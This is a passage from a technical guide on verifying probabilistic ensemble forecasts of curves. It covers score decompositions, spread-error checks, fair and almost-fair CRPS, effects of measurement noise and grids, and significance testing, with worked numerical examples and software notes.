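The sign-biased forecaster discriminates as well as the ideal one, because changing the sign of every mean would make its forecasts match the ideal ones. The average energy score for curves can be split in the same way. If all outcomes come from A and a forecaster always issues B, the uncertainty is 1.00, the discrimination is 0 and the miscalibration is 0.83, which gives B's average score of 1.83.

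### Estimating the split when every forecast is different

The inversion example was easy because the forecaster used only two probabilities. Ensembles of curves almost never repeat, so each group contains one case and its observed distribution is that single outcome. The estimated miscalibration then equals the whole average score, and the estimated discrimination equals the uncertainty. Any forecast would therefore appear to discriminate perfectly, with miscalibration as its only fault.

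The evaluator therefore has to pool similar forecasts or assume something about how forecasts relate to outcomes. For the CRPS of a single number, older methods split the Brier score at each threshold or the quantile score at each level and add up the parts. According to *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023), these methods assess the individual levels and not the forecast distribution as a whole. The paper proposes estimating the corrected distributions under the assumption that higher forecasts go with higher outcomes. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) covers forecasts of a mean or a quantile and corrects them by linear regression, which allows tests of whether the parts differ between forecasters. A regression of the outcomes on the sign-biased forecaster's means would have a slope of −1 and recover all the lost accuracy.

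Neither approach transfers directly to whole curves. Curves that cross have no natural order from low to high, and a linear correction of a mean does not change the dependence between points. A practical compromise is to split the CRPS of a few features, such as the total and the peak height. This shows whether the forecast of each feature needs relabelling or better information, but it does not split the energy score itself.

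### Ensemble spread and the error of the mean

Weather services often replace the full split with a simpler check, which compares the variance of the members with the squared error of their mean. If the outcome behaves like another member, it differs from the centre of the forecast distribution with variance σ². The mean of n members also misses that centre, with variance σ²/n. Therefore

average squared error of the mean = (n + 1)/n × average ensemble variance.

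The correction for ensemble size is 2% for 51 members and 20% for five, when the ensemble variance is calculated by dividing by n − 1. *Unbiased calculation, evaluation, and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) derives these factors and warns that using departures from a climatological mean also shifts the comparison of spread with error, because that mean comes from a limited number of years. Measurement error also raises the root mean squared error. A perfect large ensemble with a spread of 0.5 degrees would have a root mean squared error of 0.58 degrees against a thermometer whose random errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees, so the evaluator should subtract the variance of the measurement error from the mean squared error before comparing it with the ensemble variance.

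Comparing spread and error case by case is harder than comparing averages, because a small ensemble gives a noisy estimate of the forecast variance. This noise flattens the slope of the relationship between spread and error, an effect that *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) calls attenuation. Suppose the forecasts are normal and perfectly calibrated, with a true variance of 1 on half the days and 4 on the others. Regressing the corrected squared error on the ensemble variance should give a slope of 1, but the expected slope is about 0.54 with ten members and 0.87 with 51.

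Equal spread and error do not prove that an ensemble is calibrated. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, show that the expected difference between the two is

−(mean bias)² + (variance bias) − 2 × (covariance bias).

Variance bias is the variance of a member over all cases minus that of the outcome. Covariance bias is the covariance between two members minus that between a member and the outcome. The three terms can cancel. In one experiment with 50 members and 100,000 cases, the outcomes had a variance of 1 and the members a variance of 4. The covariance was 3.3 between members and 1.8 between a member and the outcome, so the ensemble variance and the squared error were both about 0.7. The rank histogram was also flat, but the members strayed too far from normal. When the ensemble mean was 3, the outcome averaged about 1.6.

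The fault showed up in the forecast probabilities of extreme events, which were much too high. Dirkson and Buehner therefore propose checking the mean bias, the variance bias and the difference between the two correlations separately. They warn that tuning an ensemble until its spread matches its error can make the forecasts worse.

The spread of an ensemble of separately trained neural networks also cannot reflect errors that all the networks share, for example because they learned from the same data. These errors cancel in every difference between members. *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026) describes this weakness for river flow. If the forecast error still exceeds the spread after correcting for the number of members, shared errors are a likely cause.

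The evaluator should compare spread and error at each point of the curve, because in an average over the curve, too much spread near the ground can offset too little spread higher up. This comparison covers only the marginals. If A is true and the forecaster issues B, the forecast variance and the squared error of the mean are both 1 at every point, but for the total of the four values, the variance is 0 and the squared error is 16. Repeating the comparison for totals and for steps between points reveals errors in dependence that the pointwise comparison misses.

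The energy score provides a similar check for the whole curve. Its average minus the average entropy equals the mean distance from the members to the outcome minus the mean distance between different members. This difference is zero on average for a calibrated ensemble of any size. For B with outcomes from A, the two distances are 2.83 and 2.00. A negative difference suggests too much spread. This check is not sufficient either. The ensemble whose members swung too far would pass it because its members are, on average, as far from the outcome as from each other.

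### The interval-score curve

In *An Interval–Score ROC Curve for Assessment, Calibration and Ensembling of Probabilistic Forecasts*, Milanesi, Capelletti and colleagues (2026) argue that no single number can represent the trade-off between narrow intervals and small misses. For each central prediction interval, from very wide to a single point, they calculate the average width and the average distance by which outcomes fall outside it. Plotting one against the other gives the IS–ROC curve, named after a similar plot for yes/no classifiers. The interval score multiplies the distance by 2/α and adds the width, so α sets how heavily misses count. Milanesi and colleagues prove that no forecaster's curve can go below that of the true distribution, because that forecaster would then have a better interval score for some α.

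If one line is lower than another everywhere, its forecaster is better whatever the penalty for a miss. If the lines cross, the choice depends on the user. In one of their examples, the outcome is equally likely to come from either of two distributions, and each of two forecasters always issues a different one. The forecaster with the narrower distribution does better for narrow intervals and the other for wide ones. A single average score would rank one above the other without showing that the ranking depends on the width of the interval.

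The line does not show whether the stated levels are right. When outcomes are standard normal, a forecaster who issues a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, gets the same line as one who issues the correct distribution. Both distributions are symmetric around 0, so they produce the same set of intervals with different labels. The Laplace forecaster's 90% interval is 4.61 wide and contains 98% of the outcomes, while the correct one is 3.29 wide. Their interval scores at the 90% level are 4.75 and 4.13. Milanesi and colleagues treat such errors as correctable, comparing the lines first and then relabeling the intervals. Users who receive the forecasts without that correction still need the interval score or the CRPS.

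The argument against using a single number is convincing for diagnosing forecasts, but less so for choosing between them. Once the forecasts' lines cross, the user has to decide how heavily to penalize misses, and that leads back to a single number.

The method also applies only to forecasts of one quantity. Averaging the widths and distances over the points of a curve gives A and B the same line. Simultaneous bands would account for the dependence between points, but the proof that the true distribution has the lowest line relies on the quantiles of a single number, so it does not cover bands. A safer extension is to draw a separate line for each feature that matters, such as the total of the four values. When outcomes come from A, A's 90% interval for the total is 8 wide and always contains the outcome, so its interval score is 8. B's interval has no width and always misses by 4, which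 gives a score of 80.

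## Errors in the measured score

An average score depends on the number of members, the grid, the instrument that recorded the outcome and the number of curves in the test, as well as on the quality of the forecast. Each of these other factors can change the score by as much as the difference between the scores of two good forecasts.

### Small ensembles

An ensemble of K curves can be either the forecast distribution itself, with probability 1/K on each curve, or a sample from a wider distribution that the forecaster could have sampled again. The formulas in the earlier sections treat the members as the whole distribution, which makes small ensembles score worse.

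Let b be the average distance between two members drawn independently. The energy score subtracts half the mean distance over all K² pairs, but K of those pairs compare a member with itself and have distance 0. The mean over all pairs is therefore b(K − 1)/K on average instead of b, and the score is too high by

b/(2K).

Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size*, proved this for the CRPS. The documentation of a Python package, scoringrules' *Ensemble forecasts*, extends it to every kernel score built on a distance, including the energy and variogram scores. The *fair* version averages only over pairs of different members:

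(1/K) Σ ‖xᵢ − y‖ − 1/(2K(K − 1)) Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, where the second sum covers i ≠ j.

The earlier hand calculation, with members at 1, 3 and 8 degrees and an outcome of 4, gave an ordinary CRPS of 1.11. The fair CRPS for the same case is 0.33.

Suppose the outcome has a standard normal distribution. The table gives expected scores for three ensembles.

| Ensemble | Ordinary CRPS | Fair CRPS |
|---|---|---|
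| 10 members from the true distribution | 0.621 | 0.564 |
| 50 members from the true distribution | 0.575 | 0.564 |
| 50 members from a distribution with its mean 0.3 too high | 0.601 | 0.589 |

The ordinary score makes the 10-member ensemble look 8% worse than the 50-member one, although both come from the same distribution. It also ranks the biased ensemble ahead of the unbiased 10-member ensemble. When an ensemble's K members come from the true distribution, the ordinary score is (K + 1)/K times the fair one. The same ratio holds for the energy score of a whole curve.

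Someone who receives 10 curves and bases decisions on those 10 alone is worse off than someone with 50, and the ordinary score measures that loss. An evaluator who wants to know which forecasting model is better, or how a model would do with more members, needs the fair score. ECMWF tests changes to its model with as few as 2 to 8 members and uses fair scores to predict the effect at the operational size. *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026) reports fair versions of all its ensemble scores for the same reason.

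Ensemble size also affects skill scores. If a 10-member ensemble is drawn from exactly the right normal distribution and can predict 17% of the variance, its CRPS skill against a complete climatology is zero, because its extra information only just makes up for its small size. A fairer reference would be 10 random members from the climatology.

The penalty also distorts threshold forecasts. In *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, Ferro considers an event with a probability of 25%. A two-member ensemble gets its best average score on the ordinary Brier score by never predicting the event. With four members, the average score is best when each member has a 17% chance of predicting the event, and with eight members, 21%. For a 1% event, even a 50-member ensemble scores best by never predicting it, according to ECMWF's *Ensemble verification and extreme events*. If i of the K members predict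 the event, subtracting i(K − i)/(K²(K − 1)) from the Brier score removes this distortion.

### Fair scores as a training target

Developers like fair scores for training because they can train with very few members. With two members, however, the fair CRPS is zero whenever the outcome lies between them, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer member. A pair at −1,000 and 1,000 degrees would therefore get a perfect score every day. The score is still sound if the members are independent draws, because a forecaster cannot then arrange for them to fall on opposite sides of the outcome.

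A second weakness remains even with independent members. Suppose three of four members equal the outcome exactly and the fourth is 20 degrees off. The fair CRPS is 0, so the training algorithm has no reason to correct the stray member. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, point out that such cases become more likely when a computer stores numbers with low precision, as it usually does in training. Their remedy for ECMWF's machine-learned ensemble is the *almost fair* CRPS:

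α × fair CRPS + (1 − α) × ordinary CRPS, with α = 0.95.

In the example, the ordinary CRPS is 1.25 and the almost fair CRPS is 0.06, which is enough to pull the fourth member back. The almost fair score keeps 5% of the usual small-ensemble penalty. Lang and colleagues trained one version of the model with four members and a finer one with only two. Each member has its own random input, so the trained model can produce any number of members.

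The almost fair score does not help when the members depend on each other. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, shows this by correcting an ensemble that was already perfect. The correction moves the ensemble mean and stretches the members around it. The table shows the correction that minimises the fair CRPS.

| Members | Fair CRPS before | Fair CRPS after | Spread divided by error after |
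|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.564 | 0.446 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 0.564 | 0.556 | 1.24 |
| 50 | 0.564 | 0.564 | 1.04 |

The correction improves the score but makes the forecast worse. All corrected members share the same ensemble mean, so they are no longer independent. Roberts found the same fault in a neural network that corrects ECMWF's weekly temperature forecasts using information from across the ensemble. The ensemble spread was about 20% larger than the error after training with nine members, and 2.8 times as large as the error after training with three. For departures from the seasonal normal, the corrected forecasts appeared clearly better in weeks 2 to 6 when scored with nine members, but with 100 members they were worse than the uncorrected ones. A second network that processed each member separately gave the same results at every ensemble size.

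With two members, a 5% share of the ordinary score is too little to stop a badly chosen pair from scoring well. If the outcome is standard normal, a pair fixed at −2 and 2 has an expected almost fair CRPS of 0.07, against 0.58 for two independent draws from that distribution (lower is better). An evaluator who doesn't know how the members were made should therefore compare the ensemble's spread with its error, and score a larger ensemble from the same system if one is available.

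### Refining, interpolating and missing points

If the weights add up to 1, a finer grid does not by itself raise the energy score. But it adds smaller features to the comparison, and forecasts and measurements often differ most in those features.

Suppose a forecast curve varies smoothly, with a standard deviation of 1 at each point and 0.2 for the step between neighbouring points. The measured curve has the same smooth part plus an irregular part, independent from point to point, with a standard deviation of 0.3.

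| Quantity | Standard deviation, forecast | Standard deviation, measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Value at one point | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Difference between two distant points | 1.41 | 1.48 |
| Step between neighbouring points | 0.20 | 0.47 |

Rank histograms at single points would look almost flat, but a histogram of the steps would be strongly U-shaped. Averaging onto a grid ten times coarser would shrink the irregular part to about 0.09 and remove most of the disagreement.

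Forecasts are smooth because a coarse model cannot represent small features, and because a model trained on squared error learns to predict an average of the possible curves, which is smoother than any of them. Lang and Magnusson describe this smoothing in the first generation of machine-learned weather models and note that it also reduces the differences between ensemble members. Lang and colleagues found that the wind field from a model trained on squared error had lost much of its fine detail after ten days, while members from a model trained on the almost fair CRPS kept theirs.

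Interpolation also smooths data. If neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.8, the average of two has only 90% of the variance of a single value. A perfect ensemble interpolated to a station halfway between grid points will therefore look slightly too narrow. Filling gaps in the measurements by interpolation smooths the outcome instead, which favours smooth forecasts. It is safer to drop the missing points from the outcome and every member, and to rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1.

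Dropping missing points is harmless only if the gaps are unrelated to the outcome. An anemometer that breaks in storms leaves a record of calm days, and forecasts that never predict storms will score well on it. Requiring complete records can also discard most of the data. Lakatos (2026), in *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts*, started with 419 German temperature stations and kept the 99 that had data for every day. Lee (2026), in *Residual Penalties Versus Algebraic Completion In Conditional Diffusion*, needed four hours of unbroken solar wind measurements from one spacecraft, and only 12.8% of the candidate windows qualified.

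### Forecasts on different grids

ECMWF now runs a machine-learned ensemble at 31 kilometres beside its physics-based one at 9 kilometres, so comparisons across grids are routine. Averaging both forecasts to the coarser grid shows which one better predicts the large-scale pattern but gives the finer forecast no credit for its detail. Interpolating both to weather stations shows which one is better for a user at a single place. This penalises the coarser ensemble for lacking local variation, although its developers could add that variation in a later step, as the flow-matching method mentioned above does by generating fine detail for coarse forecasts. The score depends on how the evaluator brings each forecast to the common grid as well as on the forecast itself.

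Scoring several scales separately avoids having to choose one. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025) uses this approach in training, with the almost fair CRPS and the same α of 0.95.

The grid of the outcome matters as much. Many weather evaluations replace measurements with an *analysis*, a gridded estimate that blends observations with a short model forecast. In *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) note that a leading benchmark starts some models from ECMWF's operational analysis and scores them against it, but starts and scores others with an older, coarser analysis called ERA5. The two groups of models therefore have different outcomes to match. Ramon and colleagues likewise warn against choosing arbitrarily between gridded and station data when evaluating seasonal forecasts.

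### Noisy measurements

If the true value varies around the forecast mean with variance s² and the instrument's error has variance τ², the measurements vary around that mean with variance s² + τ². An ensemble with the right spread for the true value is therefore too narrow for the measurements. The table shows this effect for a forecast that exactly matches the distribution of the true value, which is normal with standard deviation 1.

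| Standard deviation of the noise | Measurements inside the 90% interval | CRPS of the true distribution | CRPS after adding the noise to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 0.633 | 0.631 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.818 | 0.798 |

In 2017, Ferro identified two problems that measurement errors cause. First, proper scores are best for good forecasts of the measurements, not of the truth. In the last row, a forecaster who claims that the truth has a variance of 2 scores 0.798 and beats the one who correctly says 1. Second, scores change with the quality of the instruments. If a weather service replaced the instrument in the last row with the one in the second row, the same forecast's score would improve by 23%.

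Noise matters most at short lead times, when the ensemble spread is small, and for scores that include the slope of the curve.

One remedy is to add a random draw of the instrument's error to each member before scoring. The members and the measurement then contain the same kind of error, and if the noise is normal and of known size, the true distribution again gets the best expected score. The added errors must have the same dependence along the curve as the instrument's errors. A wrongly calibrated sensor shifts a whole temperature profile up or down, while random reading errors make it jagged, so adding the wrong kind would leave the members and the measurement mismatched. This remedy solves the first problem but not the second, since the values in the last column of the table still rise with the noise.

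The other remedy is to correct the score so that, on average, it equals the score the forecast would have had against the truth. Ferro proposed a class of such error-corrected scores, which solve both problems. Suppose a river gauge misses 10% of floods and never reports a false one, and the forecast probability of a flood is 80%. The Brier score is 0.04 if a flood occurs and 0.64 if not. The corrected score stays at 0.64 when the gauge reports no flood and becomes (0.04 − 0.1 × 0.64)/0.9 = −0.027 when it reports one. When a flood really occurs, the corrected score averages 0.9 × (−0.027) + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.04, which matches the Brier score against the truth. Single corrected scores can be negative, so only their averages are meaningful.

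The CRPS has a similar correction when the forecast and the noise are both normal. The evaluator computes the mean distance to the measurement from a forecast with the reduced variance s² − τ², and the second term from the full forecast. This gives 0.564 in all three rows of the table, but it works only while the noise is no larger than the forecast spread. An ensemble has no exact correction of this kind. Its CRPS, as a function of the outcome, has a kink at every member, whereas any corrected score would be smooth once averaged over normal noise. The evaluator has to fit a smooth distribution to the members before correcting the score, or add noise to the members instead.

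Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, treat the truth as a hidden variable. They replace the score with its expected value given the measurement, and derive this for additive normal noise and for multiplicative noise. For example, if the truth and the noise are both normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the measurement is 2, the evaluator averages the score over a normal distribution for the truth with mean 1 and variance ½. This method requires a distribution for the truth, which the forecasts under test are meant to provide. A poor assumption about that distribution would favour the forecasts that share it.

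All these methods need a good estimate of the noise. Without one, the evaluator can at least repeat the calculation with a low and a high estimate and see whether the ranking changes.

### Counting curves instead of grid points

A test of 50 curves with 100 points each produces 5,000 pointwise scores but at most 50 independent cases, because the points on a curve tend to be right or wrong together.

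Let the score difference between two forecasts have a standard deviation of 1 at every point and a correlation of 0.5 between any two points on the same curve. The mean difference over a curve with d points then has variance

(1 + (d − 1) × 0.5)/d,

which is 0.505 for 100 points. The standard error over 50 curves is √(0.505/50) = 0.10. Treating all points as independent gives 1/√5,000 = 0.014. The table shows what happens when the average difference is 0.05.

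| Way of counting | Cases | Standard error | Difference divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every grid point, 100 per curve | 5,000 | 0.014 | 3.5 |
| Every grid point, 1,000 per curve | 50,000 | 0.0045 | 11.2 |
| Curves | 50 | 0.10 | 0.5 |

If an evaluator counts each grid point as a separate observation, a finer grid makes a wrong conclusion look more convincing without adding any evidence. With 100 points per curve, this mistake would lead the evaluator to find a significant difference between two equally good forecasts 78% of the time instead of 5%.

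The remedy is to compute one score difference per curve and test those differences. Lakatos averages the scores over each group's stations on each day before testing, so the test uses 305 daily differences instead of 21,000 station values.

### Correlated curves

Successive curves are often dependent too, because weather persists and forecast periods overlap. The Diebold–Mariano statistic, published in 1995, allows for this in its standard error. For n score differences whose average is D, it is

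√n × D/σ, where σ² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …).

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γₖ is the covariance between differences k curves apart. The evaluator stops the sum at a lag beyond which dependence is negligible. If neighbouring differences have a correlation of 0.5 and the correlation halves with each further step, σ² is three times γ₀, and 300 curves provide as much evidence as 100 independent ones. Howard and Barnes made sea-level forecasts 12 weeks ahead from 184 weekly starts, which include only about 15 periods that don't overlap.

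A block bootstrap handles dependence without a formula for it:

1. Cut the series of score differences into blocks long enough that separate blocks are nearly independent.
2. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, until the new series is as long as the original.
3. Compute the average difference.
4. Repeat this several hundred times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

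Roberts uses calendar months as blocks and 500 repetitions. The 288 nine-member forecasts, started four times a month, give 72 blocks, but the 24 forecasts with 100 members give only 24. With so few blocks, the interval is uncertain and tends to be too narrow. For a skill score, the evaluator should draw the same blocks for the forecast and the reference and recompute the whole ratio each time.

Training adds another source of random variation. Lee used a fair energy score with 39 members to compare diffusion models that fill one-hour gaps in solar wind records, and resampled whole test years to get an interval for the difference in score. One training method scored better than another by 0.0028 on a score of about 1.9, and the interval included zero. Lee notes that the interval covers variation between test years for the same three pairs of trained models. Retraining them from different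 random starting points could change the difference further, so a claim about the method rather than one trained model also requires several training runs.

### Checking the scores as they arrive

The Diebold–Mariano test, like the ordinary tests of rank histograms, assumes that the evaluator fixes the number of cases in advance. An evaluator who tests at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of data and stops at the first significant result will find a difference between equally good forecasts about 19% of the time.

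*Sequential model confidence sets* (Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) extends the *model confidence set*, a group of forecasts that contains the best ones with a stated probability. The original method produces one set at the end of a fixed period. The new one produces a set after every outcome, and with 95% probability none of these sets ever leaves out a best forecast, however often the evaluator checks. It accumulates evidence in the same way as the e-values for rank histograms, and it compares any number of forecasts at once.

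The evaluator has to define "best". Arnold and colleagues distinguish forecasts expected to be best on every occasion, forecasts with the best average at every time so far, and forecasts with the best average at present. In one of their simulations, a forecaster is ideal from Monday to Saturday and slightly worse than some others on Sundays. The first and strictest definition excludes this forecaster, although no other has a better average. Only the last definition allows a method to leave the set of best methods and later return, as some did in a study of wind gusts when the weather model changed and the methods adapted to it.

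The method needs a limit on how large each score difference can be. For the CRPS, this limit can be computed from the two forecasts before the outcome is known. The triangle inequality gives such a limit for the energy score too, so the method also works for whole curves. As with e-values, forecasts for overlapping periods need extra care. Because it protects against repeated looks at the data, a sequential method usually needs more data than a single test to detect the same difference.

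### An order of work

Most of the errors above are easier to prevent than to repair. A complete evaluation can proceed as follows.

1. Fix the target: the curve or feature that matters to the user, the grid, the measurements that count as the outcome and the treatment of gaps.
2. Fix the main score, with its distance, weights and scales, using past data only. Decide between the ordinary and the fair version.
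3. Fix the reference forecast, its number of members, the test period and the size of the blocks.
4. Score the forecasts and the reference on the same cases. Report the CRPS along the curve and a few feature scores next to the main score.
5. Diagnose the result with rank histograms, a comparison of spread and error that allows for measurement noise, and a shuffled copy of the ensemble.
6. Test the differences in the main score, with one value per curve.

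The first three steps should be done before anyone has seen the test scores. Lee states that some configurations were chosen after looking at the test results, which makes small differences in those results harder to interpret. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues also consider it better in principle to fix the loss function beforehand, except when this favours one kind of model, such as a machine-learned forecast trained on the same squared error that the evaluator uses.

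The reference forecast should be specific to the place and the season. If two stations have average temperatures four standard deviations apart, a forecaster who knows only each station's own climate has no real skill, but their CRPS skill is 56% when measured against a single climatology that pools both stations.

Step 5 explains a ranking and should not replace it. In a chapter on verification, Thorarinsdottir likewise separates tools for ranking competing forecasters from tools for understanding a single one. If the diagnosis suggests a different main score, the evaluator should apply that score to new data.

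### Software

In Python, scoringrules computes the CRPS, the energy and variogram scores, and the threshold-weighted versions. By default it treats the ensemble members as the whole distribution, so an evaluator comparing ensembles of different sizes has to use the fair formulas. The Python package scores offers the same choice for the CRPS under the names "ecdf" and "fair", as its tutorial *General information about the CRPS, and how to use crps_cdf* shows. In R, the scoringRules package by Jordan and colleagues covers ensembles and many standard distributions.

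Bjerregård, Browell and colleagues (2025), in *evalprob4cast*, describe an R package for energy forecasters that combines the CRPS, the logarithmic and variogram scores and rank histograms with a search for events such as sudden ramps in wind power. It leaves out the energy score because that score has a reputation for missing wrong correlations, which the simulations described earlier only partly support. They advise users to calibrate forecasts before applying the variogram score, which ignores a constant bias. They define the false alarm rate as the share of warnings that proved wrong, so it is not comparable with the rate in the usual curve of hits against false alarms, which is the share of non-events that triggered a warning.
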